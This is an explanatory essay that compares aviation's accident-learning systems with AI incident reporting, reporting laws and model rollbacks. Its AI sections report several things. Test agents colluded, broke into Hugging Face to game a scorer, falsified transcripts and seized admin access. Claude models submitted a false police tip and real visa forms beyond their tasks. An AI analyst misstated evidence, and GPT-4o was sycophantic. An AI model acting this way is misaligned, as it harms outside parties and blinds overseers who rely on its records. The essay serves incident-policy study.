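SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's (CAST's) measures with an 83 percent fall in the US fatality rate by 2007. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008, but attributes the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". CAST's slides show an 82 percent fall in the rate of fatal accidents between 1996 and 2007. So the fall is well supported, but these figures don't isolate CAST's contribution.

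CAST estimated that contribution separately, at 73 percent, according to an article in AeroSafety World (2007) by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the work. Its analysts scored each past accident for severity and judged how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of it. In outline, the calculation is:

share of risk removed = Σ (severity × chance that the projects would have prevented the accident) ÷ Σ severity

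If two past accidents were equally severe, and the projects would have had a 90 percent chance of preventing one and a 50 percent chance of preventing the other, the share of risk removed would be 70 percent. The result depends on experts' judgements about how likely the projects were to prevent each accident, and here the experts were judging their own organisation's plan.

CAST also started from an unusually bad period. If some of the accidents of 1994 to 1997 were bad luck, the rate would have fallen afterwards even without any changes (regression to the mean). The worldwide death risk roughly halved between 1988–1997 and 1998–2007, so US airlines would probably have become safer without CAST, though more slowly.

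Better engines, terrain and collision warnings, and improved training arrived during the long decline in accident rates. Some of this progress would have happened without accident reports, since airlines also want reliable engines to avoid delays and repair bills. But the learning system also produced some of the technology. The FAA required ground proximity warnings after TWA flight 514 hit a mountain, and CAST's list of completed projects includes a terrain warning system.

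Learning from pilots' reports can also keep a technology useful after airlines install it. Voluntary reports revealed that terrain warnings sometimes sounded when pilots believed they were in no danger, and that pilots were starting to take the warnings less seriously. Analysts identified what caused the false warnings, and CAST adopted two measures to reduce them. According to the FAA, pilots then reported fewer false warnings. The warning system and the reports made each other more effective, so neither should get credit for all the lives saved.

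Differences between countries show that aviation safety depends on more than better aircraft. In 2018–2022, passengers in the group of countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Many airlines in both groups fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so much of the gap must come from maintenance, training, airports and oversight.

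It is harder to show that countries become safer by investigating more. IATA found that only 63 percent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met international obligations. Africa had the lowest share, 19 percent, and the highest accident rate. But the former Soviet region had the highest share, 81 percent, and the second-highest accident rate. North Asia had the lowest accident rate, with a share of 67 percent. This comparison is a weak test because airlines can learn from reports published on other continents. Barnett doesn't claim to explain the decline and has called for more research on its causes.

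### The argument over US safety

In "Is Air Travel Getting Less Safe?" (*The New York Times Magazine*, 12 November 2026), James Fallows, an author and private pilot, wrote that US flying was still "phenomenally safe" by every statistical measure, but that the foundations of its safety record "may be cracking". According to *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026), the NTSB replied that Fallows had distorted its remarks and that his article "sensationalizes and politicizes tragedies".

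Fallows pointed to the Washington collision, a runway incursion at LaGuardia in March 2026 and a cargo jet that overran a runway at Miami in September. He also accused the Trump administration of unlearning lessons by firing hundreds of FAA employees and gutting advisory panels. The NTSB objected to two points. It said it had never recommended the rule requiring airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience, which came from Congress. It also said the Black Hawk's crew had not neglected their traffic display; limitations in the equipment on both aircraft had prevented effective alerts.

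Daleo sided with the NTSB on the numbers. US civil aviation had about 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, down from 6.6 in 2010. The FAA recorded 26 runway incursions per million take-offs and landings in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 30 the year before.

The NTSB counted 1,156 civil aviation accidents in 2025, but that figure has little bearing on airlines because it covers all civil flying, including private aircraft. IATA, which uses a narrower definition, counted 16 accidents among all North American airlines, compared with a five-year average of 12. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce 16 or more in about one year out of six.

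Fatal crashes are now too rare to show quickly whether the risk has changed. Before the Washington collision, US passenger airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. If the true rate is one in 16 years, the chance of a five-year period without one is 73 percent. If the rate doubled, the chance would still be 54 percent. Five years without a major fatal crash would therefore be only weak evidence that the system had not deteriorated.

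Counts of close calls change sooner than the accident rate, but they are reliable only if people classify the encounters correctly. FAA reviewers, for instance, classed none of the risky encounters flagged around Washington as near midair collisions. Fallows was therefore right to look at the institutions as well as the accident rate. Homendy, the NTSB chair, said of the tower staff's warnings that "for years, no one listened", according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. She added that some FAA employees would not speak to investigators on the record because they feared retaliation.

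That evidence fits his case against the administration less well. The collision happened nine days after President Trump took office, so the years of ignored warnings came under his predecessors too. The staff cuts could also do damage, but it might take years to show up in accident figures.

The day after the article appeared, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop flights across the country for about four hours. Airlines cancelled 5,000 flights, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The failure was a sign of fragile equipment, but the FAA responded cautiously, and passengers were delayed without loss of life.

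### Which events airlines learn from

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) studied learning more directly in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. Using US data from 1990 to 2007, they tested whether an airline had fewer accidents after it or other airlines had experienced accidents or near misses. They used a Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events, with fixed effects, which compare each airline with its own record at other times. Lasting differences between careful and careless airlines therefore can't produce the result.

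Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses, but only when the risk of serious harm was obvious.

Regression to the mean may partly explain the finding about an airline's own accidents, since an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one. This matters less for the finding about other airlines' accidents. The near-miss counts, like ASRS totals, are limited because they depend on what people choose to report. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of near miss fits United's response to the Dulles approach in 1974 and Boeing's response to the broken MD-11 bearing in 2007. Both events ended harmlessly, and the people who reviewed them underestimated what could happen next time.

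*Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that those whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. The paper's explanation is that varied causes make people search more deeply, whereas a run of similar events invites a simple answer such as pilot error. The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which have a narrower range of operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

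Both studies support sharing data, because airlines can learn from each other's accidents and a pooled database contains more kinds of failure than any one airline sees. But neither study covers the period after 2007, when the FAA and the industry began combining their data, so airlines may since have become better at spotting near misses that look harmless.

### Eight conditions

The cases suggest eight conditions that help turn one failure into a correction for a whole fleet:

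1. Many near-identical copies of a design stay in service for years. One JetBlue flight led to changes on thousands of A320s because they ran the same software.
2. Evidence of the failure survives. The recorders from Air France flight 447 revealed the stall after nearly two years on the seabed.
3. People who report problems have protection. ASRS offers pilots confidentiality and, in many cases, a waiver of penalties.
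4. Someone has the job of pooling the data and reading it. Apparently nobody at Boeing connected the two MD-11 bearings that broke in August and September 2007.
5. A rule turns a small number of events into a decision. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA could compare its forecast of 15 accidents with a guideline.
6. An authority can compel every operator to make the change. The Turkish DC-10 could legally fly without the support plate that a service bulletin had specified.
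7. Engineers can check a fix before applying it. The Comets went back into service with modifications that nobody had tested against the real cause, and another broke up 16 days later.
8. Precursors appear early enough to act on. Airliners and helicopters near Washington had 85 very close encounters in about three years before the collision.

Four of these conditions look necessary, meaning that the others can't reliably make up for their absence. The shared design is the most basic. If every Comet had had different windows, the tank test would have revealed the weakness of only one aircraft. The design also has to stay in service longer than the investigation takes, or investigators will find the answer after the aircraft have been retired. A large fleet helps because it produces more reports, but it isn't essential. The MD-11 fleet was small, and inspectors still found more broken bearings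 once they knew where to look.

Without surviving evidence, engineers must guess, as the committee did after the Elba crash. But they don't need evidence from every accident. The Elba wreckage and the tank test exposed the Comet's weakness without the Naples aircraft.

Someone also has to understand what the evidence means. One wreck may be enough if it shows the fault clearly, as G-ALYP's roof did. Pooling records is essential when each event looks minor by itself or when different organisations hold the records, and both were true of the MD-11 bearings.

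The need for a power to compel fixes is less obvious, because much of aviation safety is voluntary. CAST can't order anyone to act, and UPS grounded its MD-11s on Boeing's advice before the FAA required it. Voluntary action works well when a fix is cheap or everyone can see the danger, but it is least reliable when delay saves money or the parties disagree about the risk. The NTSB had recommended 17 times in 20 years that the FAA require receivers that show pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, according to Jalopnik's *It Wasn't The Pilots*, and most aircraft still didn't have them when the jet and the helicopter collided. An authority may rarely need to use its power, but without it, unwilling operators can leave their part of the fleet unfixed.

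The other four conditions help, and some are nearly indispensable for particular hazards. Investigators solved the Comet crashes without confidential reports, and flight recorders collect data whether or not a pilot admits a mistake. Protecting people who report mistakes is essential for finding many human errors, such as a misread chart on a flight that lands safely, but it isn't essential for finding a cracked part.

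A numerical rule is not essential, since the worldwide death risk had already been falling for decades when the FAA introduced its current risk method in 2011. A rule can also give false comfort if it relies on a bad assumption, as happened with the 737 MAX. A rule is useful mainly because it makes inaction harder to defend, as it might have done with the helicopter route near Washington.

Checking a fix in advance matters less in aviation than it might elsewhere because regulators can safely ground a fleet while engineers test a repair, as they did for 20 months with the 737 MAX. The Comet's second loss happened because flights resumed too soon. If grounding the fleet were impossible or dangerous, regulators would need a tested fix.

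Early precursors are needed to prevent a first accident, when no earlier crash has supplied a warning. Some precursors arrive too late to be much use, as when the 737 MAX that crashed off Indonesia suffered the same fault only the day before. Others give years of warning, as the MD-11 bearings did. CAST started with fatal crashes and later turned to incidents, beginning with its team on runway incursions. As crashes become rarer, the system has to rely more on the harmless-looking events that Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found airlines were failing to learn from.

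## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took a week to find out. The breach is a test case for three of the conditions that help aviation learn from failures: evidence survives, people who report problems are protected, and someone pools and reads the reports.

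### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software, and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined an attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

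The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's internal monitors raised an alert. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

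So the victim announced the attack before the company running the agents knew it had caused one. An attack over the internet may leave no clear sign of whose agents carried it out, whereas a crashed airliner has a registration number. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that lawmakers require more reliable ways of tracing agents.

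### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to investigate. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from another non-profit, Redwood Research. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice and spent six days there in total. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

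OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The investigators estimated they had obtained a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Without the later visits, they would have relied on a much smaller sample picked by the company under investigation.

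OpenAI had reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

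The motive affects the remedy, because guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs have this problem. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. Any laboratory that gives agents impossible tasks can use that finding, even if its models and tests differ.

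OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response and planned fixes. The investigators couldn't establish why the models were willing to attack another company. An OpenAI researcher told them that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain part of the behaviour, but examining that was outside their remit. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the research model.

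OpenAI could strike any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said that, apart from the cuts they marked, the published report omitted nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced their drafting, but they stood by their findings.

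OpenAI's own 37-page report covered a longer period but omitted the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

In aviation, a manufacturer advises the investigators but doesn't decide what they may investigate or publish. OpenAI gave its investigators valuable help, as de Havilland did with the Comet, but it also decided what they could investigate and publish. Soon after the breach became public, METR called for independent investigators to have the power to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies would not grant it. That seems right for the most serious cases, because a company that invites investigators once can choose not to invite them next time.

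### Evidence that agents can alter

AI developers can record more than a flight recorder does. A cockpit recording captures what pilots say, while a transcript also includes a model's written reasoning and every command it gave. But unlike an aircraft, a model may try to falsify its record. Some of OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them.

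More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no case of an agent successfully deleting a message or editing a log afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until the following day.

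The amount of evidence was also a problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments that models process) long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They judged that a comparable investigation by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. It missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also summarised a plainly deceptive act by one of the attacking agents without making the deception clear. A second copy, which the investigators had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the act.

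The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were "not confident" they would have caught any. One of them half-seriously called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood, had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the work, but he expects that risk to grow with future models. A model from another developer might have been safer, though it could share some of the same weaknesses.

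Records outside the agents' reach would help more. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, using evidence from its own systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends that organisations log what agents do on their systems and check any account an agent gives of its actions. He has a commercial interest in such advice, but the breach supports it. An intruder who has altered one set of records would also have to alter the victim's to hide the intrusion.

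### The false police tip and the visa forms

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its Claude models. In one test, a model was interacting with randomly selected websites, including one that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It submitted a false tip there, presenting itself as someone who might know about a killing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model's instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly rule out filling in forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

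In another test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A department spokesman said the department had processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

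| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | by 21 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | late September | by 9 October |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of the newly disclosed cases as minimal, and the tip did little damage because the police website had flagged it as spam. But the spam flag also meant the police had no reason to ask who had sent the tip, which removed a chance of early discovery.

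Other delays were longer. OpenAI told Australia about an agent's breach of a government health portal 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar.

Pilots and mechanics can report problems they witness, but when an agent works unsupervised, there may be no human witness. Protecting reporters won't help if nobody knows there is anything to report. Aviation's closest equivalent for finding unwitnessed problems is flight data monitoring, which detects events the crew never noticed. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing its records.

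A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't cover most of the delay. Of the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the police, 72 had passed before Anthropic found the tip. American aircraft manufacturers benefit from a similar rule, since their 24 hours to report start only when they determine that a reportable failure has occurred. For AI, a duty to search the records at set intervals would probably shorten delays more than a tighter reporting deadline.

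### Laws that require reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

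California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Nobody had died or been injured. The deception clause comes closest to covering it, but the clause's last requirement leaves a lot of room for argument. US airlines, by contrast, must report smoke in the cabin and cracks beyond an accepted limit, whether or not anyone is hurt. If airlines had been required to report only injuries, the FAA would have had no mandatory reports of the broken MD-11 bearings before the Louisville crash.

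The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. But GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. A competitor could therefore remain as uninformed as TWA's crews were in 1974, when United warned only its own pilots about the approach to Dulles.

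From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the law for selecting models by the money and computing power used to train them, because an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Developers also can't observe what happens when others run open-weight models, which anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer might not see such an attack, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain.

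They also argue that the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and propose making it cheaper to file a report.

### The federal response since October

On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI) said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A federal spokesman said the process was "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The force then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a way for companies to flag incidents.

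A week later, on 16 October, three federal bodies published voluntary guidance for companies. The three were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A demand made through the press is less dependable than a regulation, because a company that disagrees can question whether the law requires it to comply.

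The guidance does supply a useful vocabulary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out two definitions:

- A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight.
- A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created an imminent or "reasonably foreseeable" risk of one.

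An event can qualify as an incident without hurting anyone or affecting anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications probably do too. The near-miss definition is harder to apply. Airlines have tended to learn from near misses only when the danger was obvious, and a company that asks whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable" may likewise overlook events that look harmless.

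An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker induced it, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent read. This separates a hijacked agent from one that exceeded its task without outside interference. But staff may not know which one they are dealing with until they investigate, so they should preserve the evidence in either case.

NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend that companies preserve the model weights and test environment as far as an investigation needs them, keep tamper-resistant logs, and analyze root causes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also ask companies to share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. If OpenAI had kept tamper-resistant logs, the investigators would have had less reason to worry about missing or altered messages.

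NIST has since published the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its main guide to handling computer security incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunctions, and to study how logging and information sharing need to change. These plans would add guidance but would not oblige anyone to report incidents.

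### Two voluntary schemes

Technology companies and researchers have proposed their own reporting systems. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's ASRS as an example. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, an online tool that came out of consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations.

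| | SAFE | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | member organisations | anyone |
| What they report | unauthorised access to other people's systems, breaches of confidential information, continued probing after the operator suspects it is unauthorised, and some near misses | any flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system |
| Who receives it | the exchange, which looks for recurring failures | developers, security bodies and databases that the reporter selects |
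| Stage | draft published 4 August 2026 | demonstration released 1 July 2026 |

SAFE members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send the exchange a confidential report within four business days. When appropriate, they would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and they would report on their fixes within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data. If these deadlines had applied to OpenAI from 20 July, its confidential report would have been due on 24 July and its preliminary public account on 19 August. OpenAI published its report on 26 August.

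The draft rules also require a company to report an incident even if its agent believed the environment was simulated, which is a common excuse. Members would keep prompts, records of the tools an agent used, and details of its permissions. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to a flight recorder. The comparison works only if the agent can't alter what the harness records.

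SAFE's main weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance. Their incidents prompted much of the debate, but the scheme would not have bound either company.

An attack that works on one AI model often works on others, but a researcher who wants to warn a dozen companies may have to spend a day or more filling in a dozen different forms. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that their scope and questions differed widely. FLARE-AI lets the researcher write one report for all the companies, with as few as six required answers. For now, though, it delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to take them.

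### Who could play NASA's part

Someone has to read the reports alongside one another. Public databases hold thousands of AI incidents, but most of these databases draw on news stories and research papers. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an event and have too little support from industry and government. Other developers can learn what happened from a news report of the false police tip, for example, but not which monitor should have caught it.

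The largest laboratories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they use this agreement. If they share only with each other, smaller developers and people who run open-weight models will miss the lessons.

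NASA is well suited to receive pilots' reports because it knows aviation, cannot punish anyone and has no commercial stake. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues that SAFE has no equivalent to NASA. SAFE's member organisations would run it, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He proposes keeping reports confidential but making their lessons public by default. He would also give public bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, a say in how SAFE classifies them.

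METR has the expertise to investigate AI incidents, and companies have let it see confidential material. But its investigators acknowledge that their work depends on good relations with those companies. NASA doesn't need airlines' goodwill to keep the Aviation Safety Reporting System running, because the FAA pays for it.

NIST is probably the best agency in the United States to receive AI incident reports. It has technical staff who test advanced models, and it doesn't regulate AI companies. However, the October guidance asks companies to send the same information to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and the White House wants to make disclosure compulsory. Companies would have more reason to be frank with NIST if a rule barred other agencies from using the reports against them, as the FAA's rule does for reports to NASA.

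### Immunity for companies

In 2023 Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system for reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation. He argued that catalogues of news stories record harm after it has happened, whereas near misses show how someone prevented it. GovAI also wants near misses reported, but it would make reporting mandatory and include incidents during training, testing and internal use. To encourage early and candid reports, it proposes testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses.

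The case for legal protection is strong because a useful incident report may list what failed, which safeguards were missing and when engineers knew, all of which could be used against the developer in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore recommends shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. SAFE offers no formal safe harbour, but its backers expect companies to share anyway because security teams already exchange information about attacks.

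A company that runs powerful agents with weak monitoring has made a decision, perhaps to save time or money, rather than a slip like a pilot mishearing a controller. ASRS offers no waiver of penalties for deliberate violations. Justin Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI providers immunity after so many containment failures. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar without a report from its pilot, but the public learned of the AI incidents only when the providers chose to disclose them. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

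A common record could exist without immunity, so that reply doesn't really answer the objection. A better answer is to protect the report without excusing the conduct, as the FAA does when a pilot tells NASA about a deliberate violation. A similar rule would let regulators and victims pursue an AI company using evidence they obtained independently. It would also need an exception for serious harm, since ASRS does not protect accounts of accidents.

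Aviation has separate reporting rules for companies and individuals. Boeing must report certain defects, while pilots and mechanics can report their own errors in confidence. The same division would suit AI. An engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet could report it confidentially, while the developer would still have to report any resulting break-in. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they warn of a catastrophic danger, but an everyday mistake like this would rarely qualify.

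Wei and Heim give another reason for separate systems. They compared reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals, dams and aviation, and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable. A regulator that fines people for what they report will soon receive fewer voluntary reports, while a confidential system gives victims little help in getting compensation. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

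Several reporting systems can also reveal more than a single system can. Airline pilots and mechanics notice when an aircraft hits a bird, but so do air traffic staff. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that these staff supplied 7 percent of the FAA's records of wildlife collisions and added detail to another 7 percent. With AI, the first to notice a problem may be customers, website owners or, as in July, the victims of an attack.

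Some proposals put accountability first. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would require developers to argue in writing, before releasing a model, that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency with the power to investigate. The FAA similarly tries to check the assumptions behind a certificate against experience in service. Defining incidents this way also avoids having to list every possible failure in advance. But the proposal applies to models already released to the public, so it would have missed much of the Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved an unreleased model.

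### Whether borrowed methods can work

*Mind the Gap*, a position paper by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues with figures from June 2025, argues that reporting methods borrowed from other fields are "doomed to fail" for attacks on AI systems. It gives three main reasons. Developers keep their models and data secret, so outsiders often can't reproduce a flaw. The same weakness may affect many models, which makes it unclear who should fix it. And researchers don't yet know what information a report must contain for others to generalise from it.

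These are good reasons to change the forms and the recipients, but they don't show that reporting is futile. Bieringer and colleagues themselves propose that an independent third party oversee it, which could examine confidential material without publishing it. FLARE-AI already lets a reporter report one flaw to several developers. Analysts also don't always need to reproduce an event. For example, NASA can notice that several crews have misunderstood the same words, even though it cannot replay the radio calls.

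The third reason is the hardest to answer. When a bearing breaks, engineers can identify the part and find every aircraft that has one. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators could tell that impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat. Other developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks, but they can't tell whether their models share whatever in OpenAI's training made the agents willing to attack another company. Finding out would require the kind of access to models and training data that METR asked for but did not get.

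## Correcting AI systems already in use

A mechanic had to take a loading device into the cockpit to remove one version of a program from an A320. AI developers can often correct a fault remotely, because a hosted model runs on computers they control and customers send it requests over the internet. All customers share the same weights, and the developer can log what the model does and return everyone to an earlier version in about a day.

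### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

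| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | concluded from early use and feedback that the behaviour was wrong |
| Late that night | changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
| Monday 28 April | began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

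The new system prompt was a stopgap, like the FAA's first order on the 737 MAX. The prompt reduced the harm quickly but didn't change the model's weights. OpenAI spread the full rollback over a day to keep the service stable. Even so, the faulty version was in use for less than a week, whereas the A320's suspect software stayed in use for 29 days after the JetBlue incident. Flattery is also much easier to notice than a rare computer fault, since anyone chatting with the model could see it.

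OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

That trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training. A model trained to win approval will tend to pass a test that measures approval. De Havilland made a similar mistake when it fatigue-tested a cabin section that its strength test had altered.

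OpenAI first said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Days later, it published a longer explanation. Several changes, including the new ratings and better use of the model's memory of past chats, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI wrote that together they had probably weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, found the first explanation thin but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage.

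Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from those it wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already had a section against sycophancy. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let faults in behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI itself chose the remedy, the deadline and these promises.

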